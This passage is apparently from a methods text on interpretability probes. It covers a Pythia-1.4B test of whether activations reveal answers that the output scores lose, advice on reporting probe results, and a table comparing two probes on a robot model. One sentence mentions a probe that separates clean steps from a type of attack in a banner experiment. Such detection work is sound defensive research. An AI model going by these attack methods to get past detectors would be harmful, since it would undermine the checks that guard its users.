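Ravulapalli and Chadha estimated this difference on 193 errors by the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. They found no advantage for the activation, whose decoder was 14.0% accurate, compared with 18.1% for the scores' decoder. The test was weak because the decoders had only about 20 training examples for each of 25 possible answers, and guessing among the six answers in the prompt would have been 16.7% accurate. In a separate set of trials, a probe at a selected layer was right on 225 of the same model's 272 errors, so better decoders might have found a difference.

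Even if the activation clearly outperformed the scores, that would show only that the scores had lost information, not why the model answered wrongly. The word "withheld" also suggests that the model made a choice, which none of these measurements can detect.

### A form for reporting probe results

Many of these errors are easier to see when a report has a separate entry for each probe. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting control tasks, results across layers, and stability across random seeds and data splits. Li, Fan and Zhuang also list which claims a result supports. For their banner experiment, researchers can claim that the probe distinguishes clean steps from this type of attack in this test set, but not that it detects malicious content.

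The robot experiment by Bhardwaj and colleagues shows why separate entries matter. The evidence came from two probes, but the researchers summarise it as a single linear probe that recovers task progress, responds correctly to changed instructions and fails to steer the robot.

| Field | Probe at layer 0 | Probe at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Progress through the demonstrated task | Progress on the task in the current instruction |
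| Labels | Share of the demonstration's time remaining | The same, but always 1 after a changed instruction |
| Layer | 0 of the language model | 10 of the language model |
| Token | Average over all tokens | Average over all tokens |
| Probe class | Linear | Linear, trained on changed instructions as well |
| Controls | Nonlinear probes did much worse on shuffled labels; changing the instruction hardly affected the linear probe's output | Changing the instruction moved the output close to 1 |
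| Intervention | A push equal to 20% of the task did not carry through to later layers or produce the later actions | None |
| Claim | Time remaining is linearly decodable in simulated demonstrations (R² = 0.95), but one push at one strength did not steer the robot | A linear probe can learn to respond to the instruction, with much lower accuracy on normal data (R² = 0.33) |

The failed push therefore gives no evidence about the direction that responds to instructions. The label of 1 also rests on an assumption by Bhardwaj and colleagues that the robot had made no progress on the new task. In a separate test, they named a different fruit in the instruction, and the robot still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. The layer-0 probe may therefore have been right about what the robot was doing, even though its output did not reflect the new instruction.
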